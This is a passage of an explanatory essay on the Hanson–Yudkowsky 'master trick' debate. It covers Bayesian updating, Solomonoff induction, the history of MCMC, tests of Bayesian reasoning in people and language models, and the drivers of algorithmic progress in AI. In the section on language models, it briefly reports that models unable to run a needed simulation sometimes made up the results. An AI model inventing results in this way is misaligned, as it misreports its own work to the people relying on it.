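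Productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) is a closer measure of knowledge. Economists usually assume that it grows by a steady percentage, but *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that it grows by a steady amount. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year, its growth rate is 2% at first and 1% when it reaches 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for many countries and periods.

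Philippon estimates that the yearly gains became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. These dates fit Hanson's distinct episodes better than smooth acceleration, but they don't support his single industrial mode, because the first precedes the steam engine by decades and the last falls long after industry had spread.

### One insight or a threshold?

Hanson's paper offers two explanations for why growth jumped, if it did. An economy might need a certain size, density or level of technology before a faster mode of growth can work. Or each person might have a tiny chance of discovering the new mode, so a larger economy finds it sooner. Only the second involves a master trick, but Hanson points out that both predict a jump at about the time the economy reaches a particular size.

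For example, suppose each person has a 1 in 100 billion chance each year of making the discovery. Five million people would wait 20,000 years for it on average, and 500 million people would wait 200 years. The historical record would show almost nothing for thousands of years and then a jump once the population reached the hundreds of millions. A population threshold at that size would produce the same record.

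A takeoff can happen without an especially important discovery. Roodman ran two simulations in which technology, capital, population and education build one another up. Both followed the same rules, started with the same population and included no major discovery, but the other three inputs started at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The economy with the higher value barely changed for thousands of years and then exploded around 1800, while the other never escaped poverty.

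Growth figures alone are therefore not enough to distinguish an insight from a threshold. Doing so also requires evidence of whether people already had the idea long before growth changed, as Ibn al-Haytham did with experiments and the harvesters at Ohalo II may have done with planting.

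## Is Bayesian updating a master trick for learning?

Yudkowsky's first candidate for a master trick was learning, or Bayesian updating. It is easier to test than science or farming because the rule is a single equation and historians know roughly when people first knew it. Thomas Bayes's essay became public in 1763, but statisticians could not apply the rule to most complicated problems until about 1990.

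### The rule and an example

The conditional probability P(H | E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given some evidence E. By definition, it is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of the evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

In the same way, P(E | H) = P(H and E) / P(H), so P(H and E) = P(E | H) × P(H). Substituting this into the first equation gives Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

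P(H) is called the prior, and P(H | E) the posterior.

Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 healthy people, 495 test positive. So only 90 of the 585 people who test positive, or about 15%, are ill. If all 585 take a second test, 81 of the ill and about 25 of the healthy will test positive again, so a second positive result raises the probability of illness to about 77%.

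The calculation is shorter with odds. A positive result is 18 times as likely for an ill person as for a healthy one (90% against 5%), so each positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 18, from 1:99 to 18:99 and then to 324:99. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If the same harmless antibody triggers both tests, the second result adds almost no evidence.

The derivation doesn't depend on the medical example. H could be a claim about a suspect's guilt or a planet's mass, as long as someone can work out how strongly each hypothesis predicts the evidence. The rule therefore easily meets two of the conditions for a master trick, since it is a definite idea that one person can teach another and it works in any domain.

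### Why the rule is not an algorithm

Yudkowsky conceded in the transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky that exact updating takes too much computation. For example, a doctor who wants to reason about 100 yes-or-no facts, such as symptoms and diseases, needs a probability for every combination of them. A table of those probabilities would have 2^100 entries, or about 10^30. A computer that read a billion entries a second would need about 40 trillion years to read the table once.

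Most of the table is redundant, because most facts depend directly on only a few others. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies. If each of the 100 facts depends directly on at most three others, 800 numbers are enough.

But a small network can still be hard to use. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so a fast method for every network would also provide a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Cooper's proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each unknown in the puzzle gets a 50% chance of being true, and one extra variable is true only if all the puzzle's conditions hold. The probability of that variable is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could compute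 it could solve the puzzle.

Guaranteeing even a rough answer is hard. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that it is also NP-hard to guarantee an answer within any fixed margin smaller than 50 percentage points, which is the margin achieved by guessing 50% every time.

These results concern the worst case, and many real networks are easy. But a shortcut that works on one kind of network may fail on another. A practical learner therefore needs methods suited to the problems it meets, and Hanson would count many of those methods as content.

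### Where do the hypotheses and the prior come from?

If 10% of people had the disease instead of 1%, one positive result would imply a 67% chance of illness instead of 15%. The answer depends heavily on the prior, which the rule does not supply. A doctor can estimate the prior from earlier patients, but a scientist with a new theory has no earlier cases to count.

One way to choose a prior is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how people describe the possibilities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. The chance that a cube's side is under half a metre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely, but 1/8 if all volumes are, because a half-metre cube has an eighth of the volume of a one-metre cube. Fienberg (2006), in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become "Bayesian"?*, calls a prior that expresses ignorance the "statistical holy grail"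 and notes that people are still looking for it.

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general solution in the 1960s that supplies both the hypotheses and the prior:

1. Take every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data.
2. Halve a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length, so that a program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data so far.
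4. Predict the next item by a weighted vote of the programs that remain.

Solomonoff later proved that if the data come from any process a computer can simulate, the method's total expected error stays finite however long it runs. The limit on this error depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the process. This is the purest form of Yudkowsky's master trick, because one short recipe learns any computable pattern without prior knowledge of the subject.

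No computer can run Solomonoff's method, however. It would have to determine whether a program that has produced nothing so far will eventually make a prediction, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever finish. Limiting the method to programs of up to 100 bits and giving each a time limit would make it computable, but that leaves about 10^30 programs to run. The prior is also not completely neutral, because the choice of programming language affects which programs are short, although this matters less as data accumulate.

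### Two centuries with the rule

Bayes wanted to calculate how likely it is that an event's true probability lies between two values, based on how often the event has happened in a number of trials. According to *Computing Bayes* (Martin, Frazier and Robert, 2022), he found the formula but could calculate the answer exactly only when there were few successes or few failures. In other cases he could find only upper and lower bounds. The historian Stephen Stigler has speculated that this is why Bayes never published his essay on the problem, which his friend Richard Price presented after his death.

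Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the same rule in 1774, apparently without knowing of Bayes. He also showed that with enough data the posterior is close to a bell curve, which is much easier to work with. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, describes this work as the first widely read presentation of the method. Laplace started by assuming that every value of the unknown probability is equally likely. Under that assumption, the probability of another success after x successes in n trials is (x + 1)/(n + 2), so after seven heads in ten flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 67%.

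People then used the rule for more than a century under the name "inverse probability". Philosophers and mathematicians such as George Boole and John Venn objected to its equal priors, but Fienberg explains that it remained the usual method because nobody had a workable alternative. Ronald Fisher learned it as a student at Cambridge in 1909 and gradually abandoned it between 1912 and 1922.

Fisher and other frequentists took probability to mean how often something happens in the long run. On this view a hypothesis has no probability, because it is either true or false. A frequentist asks how often data this extreme would occur if the hypothesis were true. In the medical example, a healthy person tests positive 5% of the time. Frequentist methods needed no prior, and researchers could apply them with printed tables and a desk calculator. The older approach began to revive in the 1950s, and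 English-speaking statisticians started to call it "Bayesian" only around then.

This history counts against the idea that a lack of Bayes' rule had held learning back. Statisticians used it as their standard method throughout the nineteenth century, and many twentieth-century discoveries relied on competing methods. The "modern statistics" in Krauss's list of influential tools dates from 1925, when Fisher published his handbook for researchers.

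### How Markov chain Monte Carlo works

The simplest way to compute a posterior is to try every combination of values on a grid. With 20 unknowns and ten values for each, the grid has 10^20 combinations. The physicists who designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos faced the same difficulty with large numbers of particles.

One of them, Stanislaw Ulam, had tried in 1946 to calculate the chance of winning a game of solitaire, and realised that he could play many games at random and count the wins. In 1953 Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues extended this idea to distributions that nobody could sample from directly. Their method, now the basis of Markov chain Monte Carlo, works like this for a Bayesian problem:

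1. Start with any values for the unknowns.
2. Propose a small random change to them.
3. Multiply prior by likelihood for the new values and for the old ones, and divide the first result by the second.
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio, or else count the old values again.
5. Repeat many times and discard the early steps, which depend on the starting point.

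The share of steps spent at any set of values approaches that set's posterior probability. The method avoids computing P(E), usually the hardest part of Bayes' rule, because P(E) is the same for the old and new values and cancels out.

The medical example has only two possible values, ill and healthy, with odds of 324:99 after two positive tests. The program always accepts a move from "healthy" to "ill", and accepts a move from "ill" to "healthy" with probability 99/324, or about 31%. In the long run, it must make equal numbers of moves in each direction, so it spends 77% of its steps at "ill", the same answer as before.

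Gibbs sampling, a later version, changes one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Suppose a researcher has exam results from many schools and wants each school's true average, the national average and the amount of variation. Calculating all of these together is very hard, but it is easy to draw a plausible average for each school with the national figures fixed, and then new national figures with the schools' averages fixed. The program repeats these steps thousands of times.

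### The rule, the sampler or the computer?

Most statisticians did not adopt these methods until Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith published a paper on Gibbs sampling in 1990. Robert and Casella (2008), in *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, recall the audience's shock when Smith presented the general method at a workshop in June 1989. By February 1991, speakers at a conference in Ohio were applying it to HIV, archaeology, gene mapping and economics. Robert and Casella write that many problems once thought hopeless "cracked open like eggs". They took part in these events and give no count of publications, but the range of subjects at the Ohio conference supports their account.

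This is the pattern Yudkowsky described, in which a core insight is followed by fast, specialised progress in many fields. But it is hard to say what the insight was, because Bayes' rule was already 227 years old and the sampling method was 37.

Lack of computing power explains part of the delay. Metropolis's team needed four or five hours for fewer than 100 rounds of their simulation, on a machine that few people could use. Martin and colleagues credit both faster, more widely available computers and the recognition that people could sample a complicated distribution through simpler conditional ones. But gradual improvements in computers don't fully explain why the method spread suddenly. Robert and Casella think everything necessary was in place by the mid-1980s.

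W. K. Hastings had also published a more general version of the idea in a leading statistics journal in 1970, including an early form of Gibbs sampling that everyone overlooked. Julian Besag, who had developed some of the underlying theory, wrote in 1975 that the technique was unlikely to be much help in most situations. According to *The Convergence of Markov chain Monte Carlo Methods* (2017), statisticians distrusted it because each sample depends on the one before, which made it hard to prove when the results would be reliable. The same paper attributes much of the technique's spread to BUGS, a program that did the sampling for its users.

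Tanner and Wong (2011), in *From EM to Data Augmentation*, argue for a deeper reason. Problems in statistics have a different structure from problems in physics, and the physicists' method became practical for them only when people added well-chosen extra unknowns that made each step easy. Tanner and Wong introduced such a technique themselves in 1987, so they are not neutral, but they do identify real work that was needed before the method could be used generally.

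The sampler is the best candidate for a master trick, because it was a definite procedure and work in many fields sped up soon after people adopted it. But it depended on Bayes' rule and on cheap computers, so the whole development was closer to what Yudkowsky called a cascade. Progress afterwards also took many separate steps. Martin and colleagues describe newer methods for problems with very many unknowns, enormous datasets or likelihoods that nobody can write down. And a sampler only carries out the updating. A statistician still has to supply the model, so the sampler was a master trick for statistics more than for learning in general.

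### Can one method learn everything?

Hanson told Yudkowsky that he doubted a mind could be "smart in the abstract" without being smart about particular things. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, partly with William Macready, seem to support him. One of them is that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases outside their training data.

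A coin that has landed heads ten times shows why. If all sequences of eleven flips are equally likely, only two begin with ten heads, one ending in heads and the other in tails. The chance of another head is therefore 50%, and further flips would never change that. Laplace's formula gives 11/12, or about 92%. Both calculations follow Bayes' rule, so the difference comes entirely from the prior. Laplace treated all biases of the coin as equally likely, which makes past flips evidence about future ones.

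The theorem is therefore a problem for a general learner only if all problems are equally likely. In that case nearly everything would look like random noise, and nobody could learn anything. Our world has regularities, so a learner can do well in many domains if its prior favours the kinds of regularity that occur. Hanson and Yudkowsky could still disagree about how much a good prior has to contain. Solomonoff's preference for short programs takes one sentence to state, but a prior that lets a learner succeed with limited data and computing power may need a lot of detail.

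### When every hypothesis is wrong

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi raised a different objection in a 2013 paper on the philosophy of Bayesian statistics. They argued that good Bayesian researchers do much more than update. They build a model, fit it, compare data simulated from it with the real data, and change it if the two look different. Researchers cannot discover by updating alone that all their hypotheses are false, because updating only moves probability towards the least bad ones.

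Suppose a machine produces heads and tails in strict alternation, but a researcher assumes that the flips are independent and tries to estimate the coin's chance of heads. After 1,000 flips, under the posterior, that chance is almost certainly between 47% and 53%, and the researcher still gives the next flip a 50% chance of being heads. Checking the model would expose the mistake at once, because the flips switch between heads and tails 999 times, and independent flips would switch only about 500 times.

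A strict Bayesian can reply that the researcher should have included alternation among the hypotheses. Solomonoff's method avoids this problem because it includes every computable pattern. But people cannot list every possibility in advance, an objection O'Donohue and Buchanan also made to Platt's "strong inference". Bayes' rule has no step for coming up with a new hypothesis, which is a large part of learning.

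### Do people update this way?

The best evidence that brains approximate Bayesian updating comes from perception and movement. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge the height of a ridge they could see and feel. When the researchers made the image less reliable, people relied more on touch, by nearly the amount implied by Bayes' rule. In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert had people point at a target while a cursor briefly showed their hand's position, shifted to one side. Participants learned the usual size of the shift and relied on it more when the view of the cursor was blurred.

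People do much worse with explicit probabilities. In a 1978 study, researchers asked 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely a person with a positive test result was to be ill, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false-positive rate. The chance is about 2%, but only 11 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%. But Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that correct reasoning on such problems rose from 16% to 46% when the problems used counts of people instead of percentages.

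The doctors gave the evidence too much weight and the prior too little, but people can also give the evidence too little weight. In experiments that Ward Edwards and others ran in the 1960s, people saw chips drawn from one of two bags, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%. Eight red chips out of twelve make the mostly red bag 97% likely, but people typically said between 70% and 80%.

In 2012 Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis complained that researchers often choose a prior after seeing how people behave, and that almost any behaviour then looks Bayesian. This criticism applies less to Körding and Wolpert, who controlled the shifts people learned from. Others remain optimistic about the general approach. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, argues for combining language with Bayesian models and probabilistic programs, which describe how chance events produce data.

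Even if the brain approximates Bayes' rule in perception, this does not show that it uses one general procedure. Evolution could have produced separate mechanisms for sight, touch and movement that each come close to the best answer. That would fit Hanson's picture of the mind as well as Yudkowsky's.

### Do language models update this way?

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to learn something like Bayesian updating. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove that when a system is trained to predict what comes next, the best it can do is make the Bayesian prediction, whatever its design. The proof assumes unlimited data and capacity, so they also tested what small networks learn in practice.

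In one task, each sequence used a new secret code that paired each of 20 inputs with a different one of 20 outputs. For each new input, an ideal learner gives equal probability to every output not yet used. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 such codes and the networks trained on only 100,000, so memorising them could not help. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, matched the ideal uncertainty to within about a thousandth of a bit, while simpler networks of similar size were much further off. In a separate memory task, a transformer recalled the right item every time, while an older design called an LSTM did no better than chance. These results support Yudkowsky's view that architecture can matter enormously, but they come only from networks trained on one artificial puzzle at a time.

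Results with general-purpose language models are more mixed. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models a series of flips from a biased coin. They found that the models broadly updated as they should and that most errors came from poor priors. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, gave seven open models up to 100 flips, one at a time, and compared their predictions with Laplace's formula. The predictions moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often became far too confident.

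*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Atkinson, 2025) found that larger and more capable models updated their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. One stricter test of consistency is that someone who expects to believe tomorrow that rain is 70% likely should already believe it today. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which language models broke a rule of this kind, which any Bayesian learner must follow.

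*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommended one of three flights to a simulated customer, then saw which one the customer preferred. After the first and last rounds, the researchers tested the assistant on new sets of flights, where guessing would be right 33% of the time.

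| Assistant | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model | 37% | 37% |
| The same model trained on the right answers | 50% | 61% |
| The same model trained to imitate the Bayesian program | 57% | 76% |

Imitating the Bayesian program worked better than learning from the right answers, even though the program often guessed wrong. Qiu and colleagues had expected this, because the program's guesses show a model how to stay uncertain when there is little evidence. The improvement also carried over to choosing hotels and shopping online. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two trained models. The model trained on the Bayesian program agreed with the program's choices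 84% of the time, and the other model did so 69% of the time. The first model also had a more accurate internal estimate of the customer's preferences. Replacing the second model's estimate with this one improved the second model's choices, but closed only part of the gap.

More recent models do much better when they can reason before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented protein types with unfamiliar names and properties, so that models could not rely on what they had read. Each model had to identify one of eight types by choosing from six experiments and updating its probabilities after each. Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. Three of the models could also reason, and with reasoning switched on they came close to the exact posterior.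 One of them, Gemma 4 31B, matched the ideal Bayesian throughout.

Filbry and colleagues then made the problem too complicated for an exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one. Models in this position sometimes made up the results. When the researchers let Gemini run code, it wrote a random-sampling program and again matched the ideal.

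These models had become useful in many fields while still updating badly on simple problems, so their capability cannot have come from explicit skill with Bayes' rule. Agarwal and colleagues' theorem is compatible with a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, that training pushes a model towards Bayesian predictions without anyone programming the rule into it. But on the hardest protein problems, Gemini succeeded by combining Bayes' rule with a sampling method and a computer to run it on, the same combination statisticians had needed. It had learned the rule and the sampling method from what people had written about them.

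## Has machine learning advanced by one general algorithm or by many improvements?

The way developers train language models is a better candidate for a master trick than Bayes' rule, since skill with Bayes' rule is not what made the models capable. Developers made nearly all the leading AI systems of late 2026, from chatbots to weather forecasters, by training a neural network with gradient descent, using a lot of data and computing power. This recipe is the closest thing AI has to a general learning algorithm, meaning one procedure that can produce skill in many unrelated domains. But people have also added a great deal to it, and it is not obvious whether the recipe or the additions contributed more to AI's progress.

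### The shared recipe

A neural network is a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat". The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. Gradient descent improves them in small steps:

1. Run the network on some examples and measure how wrong its outputs are.
2. Work out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller.
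3. Move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Repeat with new examples, often millions of times.

Suppose a network has a single weight and its output is the weight times the input. The input is 2 and the right answer is 6. If the weight is 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. A larger weight would reduce the error, so the program raises it to, say, 1.8. The output is now 3.6 and the squared error is 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3, where the error is zero. A large language model is trained in the same way, but it has billions of weights and its task is to predict the next word of a text.

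All of this was already known when it started to succeed. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, an efficient way to carry out step 2 in a network with many layers. The turning point came 26 years later with AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. For 15% of the test images, its five best guesses did not include the right label, compared with 26% for the best rival program. Like the samplers that made Bayesian statistics practical, backpropagation needed cheap computing to succeed, and it also needed people to collect and label enough pictures.

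### What each field still needed

Researchers then took the recipe to one field after another, but they had to add something in each.

| Field | Landmark system | What its developers added |
|---|---|---|
| Images | AlexNet, 2012 | Labelled photographs, and a design that applies the same pattern detectors to every part of a picture |
| Board games | AlphaZero, 2017 | The rules of each game, a search through possible moves, and millions of games against itself |
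| Language | GPT-3, 2020 | Hundreds of billions of words and, for later chatbots, people's ratings of the answers |
| Proteins | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | About 170,000 known protein structures, related sequences from other species, and some built-in geometry |
| Weather | GraphCast, 2023 | 39 years of reconstructed global weather, and a mesh of points covering the Earth |
| Mathematics | AlphaProof, 2024 | Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and millions of problems translated into it |

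Most of these additions are content, and some took far longer to produce than the networks did. Biologists spent about half a century measuring the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. GraphCast learned from reconstructions of past weather that meteorologists had made by combining old observations with physical models, the same kind of model it later outperformed at forecasting.

Even so, the recipe spread much faster than the experimental method. Redi and Pasteur used the same kind of control nearly two hundred years apart, whereas AlphaFold 2 came only eight years after AlexNet. The recipe also had the same role in all six systems, since each learned by gradient descent on a neural network.

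Weather forecasting still relies on specialised networks. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

Machine learning for mathematics has moved towards general models. In 2025 language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary prose, without the formal proof language Lean. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes a much harder result in number theory, proved by AI agents using a version of the general model Gemini 4. A mathematician, Carlo Pagano, guided the agents, and a computer checked the main theorems. A general model can now replace many of the specialised methods, but expert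 guidance and reliable checking still help.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods had prevailed throughout the history of AI. He observed that researchers kept building their own knowledge of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, notably search and learning, eventually did much better. He called the lesson bitter because many researchers had wanted the methods built on human knowledge to win.

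People usually cite the essay in favour of general algorithms, but it also supports two of Hanson's claims. Sutton gave much of the credit to the falling cost of computing, as Hanson had in 2011, and like Hanson he thought the contents of a mind were enormously complex. He concluded that researchers should stop writing those contents in by hand and build programs that can discover them, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of how to make a mind.

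Sutton does not regard language models as a clear success for his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they use enormous computing power but also depend on enormous amounts of human knowledge. They learn by imitating what people write rather than from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. Developers now use a good deal of reinforcement learning, but on models already trained on human text.

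### Taking out improvements one at a time

Algorithmic progress means using better methods to reach a given level of AI performance with less computing power. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it had made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. A gain that large could come from a few big changes or many small ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much individual improvements contributed to the efficiency of a small modern language model, a Transformer with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, retrained the model, and recorded how much computing power it needed to predict unseen text as well as the original did. If the model needed twice as much with the older component, they counted the newer one as a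 twofold gain.

| Newer component | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each stage of the network instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67-fold |
| A "rotary" method of representing word order | 1.44-fold |
| SwiGLU, a different formula inside each layer | 1.17-fold |
| A simpler way of rescaling the signals | 1.09-fold |
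| A different schedule for shrinking the steps during training | Under 1.05-fold |

Most of these gains are under 1.5-fold, and together they are worth even less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with four older components. Multiplying the separate gains, they expected the modern Transformer to be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Testing parts separately therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

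They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. The total gain was 7.9-fold, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Adding other researchers' estimates for three things they had not tested raised the total to about 76-fold:

- better training data (3-fold)
- better ways of splitting text into units (1.6-fold)
- mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word (2-fold)

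That still left a factor of about 290 between their total and the estimate of 22,000.

The small gains that Gundlach and colleagues tested did not multiply, which is a problem for a simple version of Hanson's view. Twenty improvements of 10% make a machine 6.7 times as good only if the gains multiply. If the gains they tested are typical, a long list of them may add up to surprisingly little.

### Why a method's value can depend on scale

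The missing factor may come from methods that help more in larger training runs. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps information about earlier words in a memory of fixed size. A Transformer uses a technique called attention, which can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million weights, and measured how quickly their errors fell.

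Some error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict every next word. Each tenfold increase in computing power cut the avoidable part by about 19% for the Transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The LSTM needs about 24 times as much computing power to match what the Transformer gains from ten times as much. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase, and nearly 90-fold over five of them. The modern and retro Transformers, by contrast, improved at almost the same rate, so the newer components helped about as much at every size tested.

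The other change that depended on scale corrected an earlier rule for spending extra computing power. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend it mostly on larger networks. A developer who followed their formula with ten times the computing power would make the network about 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much training text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that size and text should grow equally, to about 3.2 times each in this case, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. Kaplan's rule wasted little computing power in runs of the size he had studied, but the waste increased as runs grew.

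Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to the largest training runs of 2023. Their estimated total was 3,360-fold.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

These numbers support Yudkowsky's view more than any of the evidence from steam engines, refineries or patents did. Two changes account for 88% of the gain, and one of them is a specific idea used for language, images, proteins and much else. In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that examples of large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence, and the Transformer appears to be such an example.

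But it brought such large gains only because companies kept spending more on computing power. With computing power fixed at the level of a very small training run, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20-fold over about a decade, less than the 32-fold they attribute to better hardware over ten years. They also show that the choice of baseline can make one old idea look like constant invention. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when measured against an LSTM, but it gains nothing after the initial doubling when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

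The Transformer also combined several earlier advances, which makes it as hard to credit to one idea as Watt's engine. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues had introduced attention for translation in 2014, and other researchers had recently developed the optimiser and the shortcut connections that made deep networks trainable. The 2017 team's main contribution was to show that attention alone could replace the LSTM.

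### How firm is the estimate?

The 3,360-fold total is sensitive to small errors. If the difference between the two rates of improvement were 25% larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the measured results at a small scale, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two big changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

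In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho, who led the 22,000-fold estimate, finds the argument about scale persuasive but not conclusive. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) He objects that an earlier version of the study extended its curves by a factor of about 100,000. Scale also cannot easily explain why models improved during a year when training runs hardly grew. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

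Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, suggests in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of scale. It cites two papers on mixture-of-experts designs, which estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold instead of 2-fold. In both papers, the gain grew with computing power. If these estimates are right, mixture-of-experts belongs with the two big changes as a third, though the estimates of its size differ widely.

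The main challenge concerns data, on which Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer text raised efficiency 12-fold, compared with only 3.7-fold for newer designs.

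The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The newest drew on scrapes of the whole internet and used a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Building these collections took much patient scraping, sorting and filtering, which is closer to Hanson's incremental gains than to a new architecture.

This result is consistent with the finding about the Transformer, because Patel and Han's earliest design was already a Transformer. It suggests that most of the later gains came from content. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text too, and that the main value of newer designs may be to make very large training runs possible. The 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains also overlapped. They multiply to 44, but the yearly rate Patel and Han report for both together implies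 only about a 15-fold gain over the six years.

Steven Byrnes, who expects intelligence to have a simple core that researchers have yet to find, reaches a similar conclusion about designs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the right settings for it, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that this reduction combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. He has never trained a language model, and other combinations would also multiply to 600.

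These estimates all leave out one of the most important recent changes. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them when a checkable answer is right. Forethought thinks this has probably produced the largest single improvement in AI performance of the last few years. It is another definite idea that works in several fields, especially mathematics and programming. But a model must already get some answers right for there to be anything to reward, so the method would have been of little use with the models of 2012.

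Sutskever sees the same alternation between ideas and scale. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026. If he is right, AI still needs large ideas, though we can't tell from his forecast how many.

### Learning from what people wrote

Hanson predicted that an AI would need a vast store of content, and language models have one. Developers train them on a large share of what people have published, from textbooks to forum arguments. Without that text, the same network and algorithm would produce nothing useful.

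Developers also add particular skills on purpose. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if AI were close to learning as people do, since a person can pick up such skills on the job. By the same reasoning, AI might need millions of examples of every occupation, which could take decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an acceleration in AI but probably not stop it.

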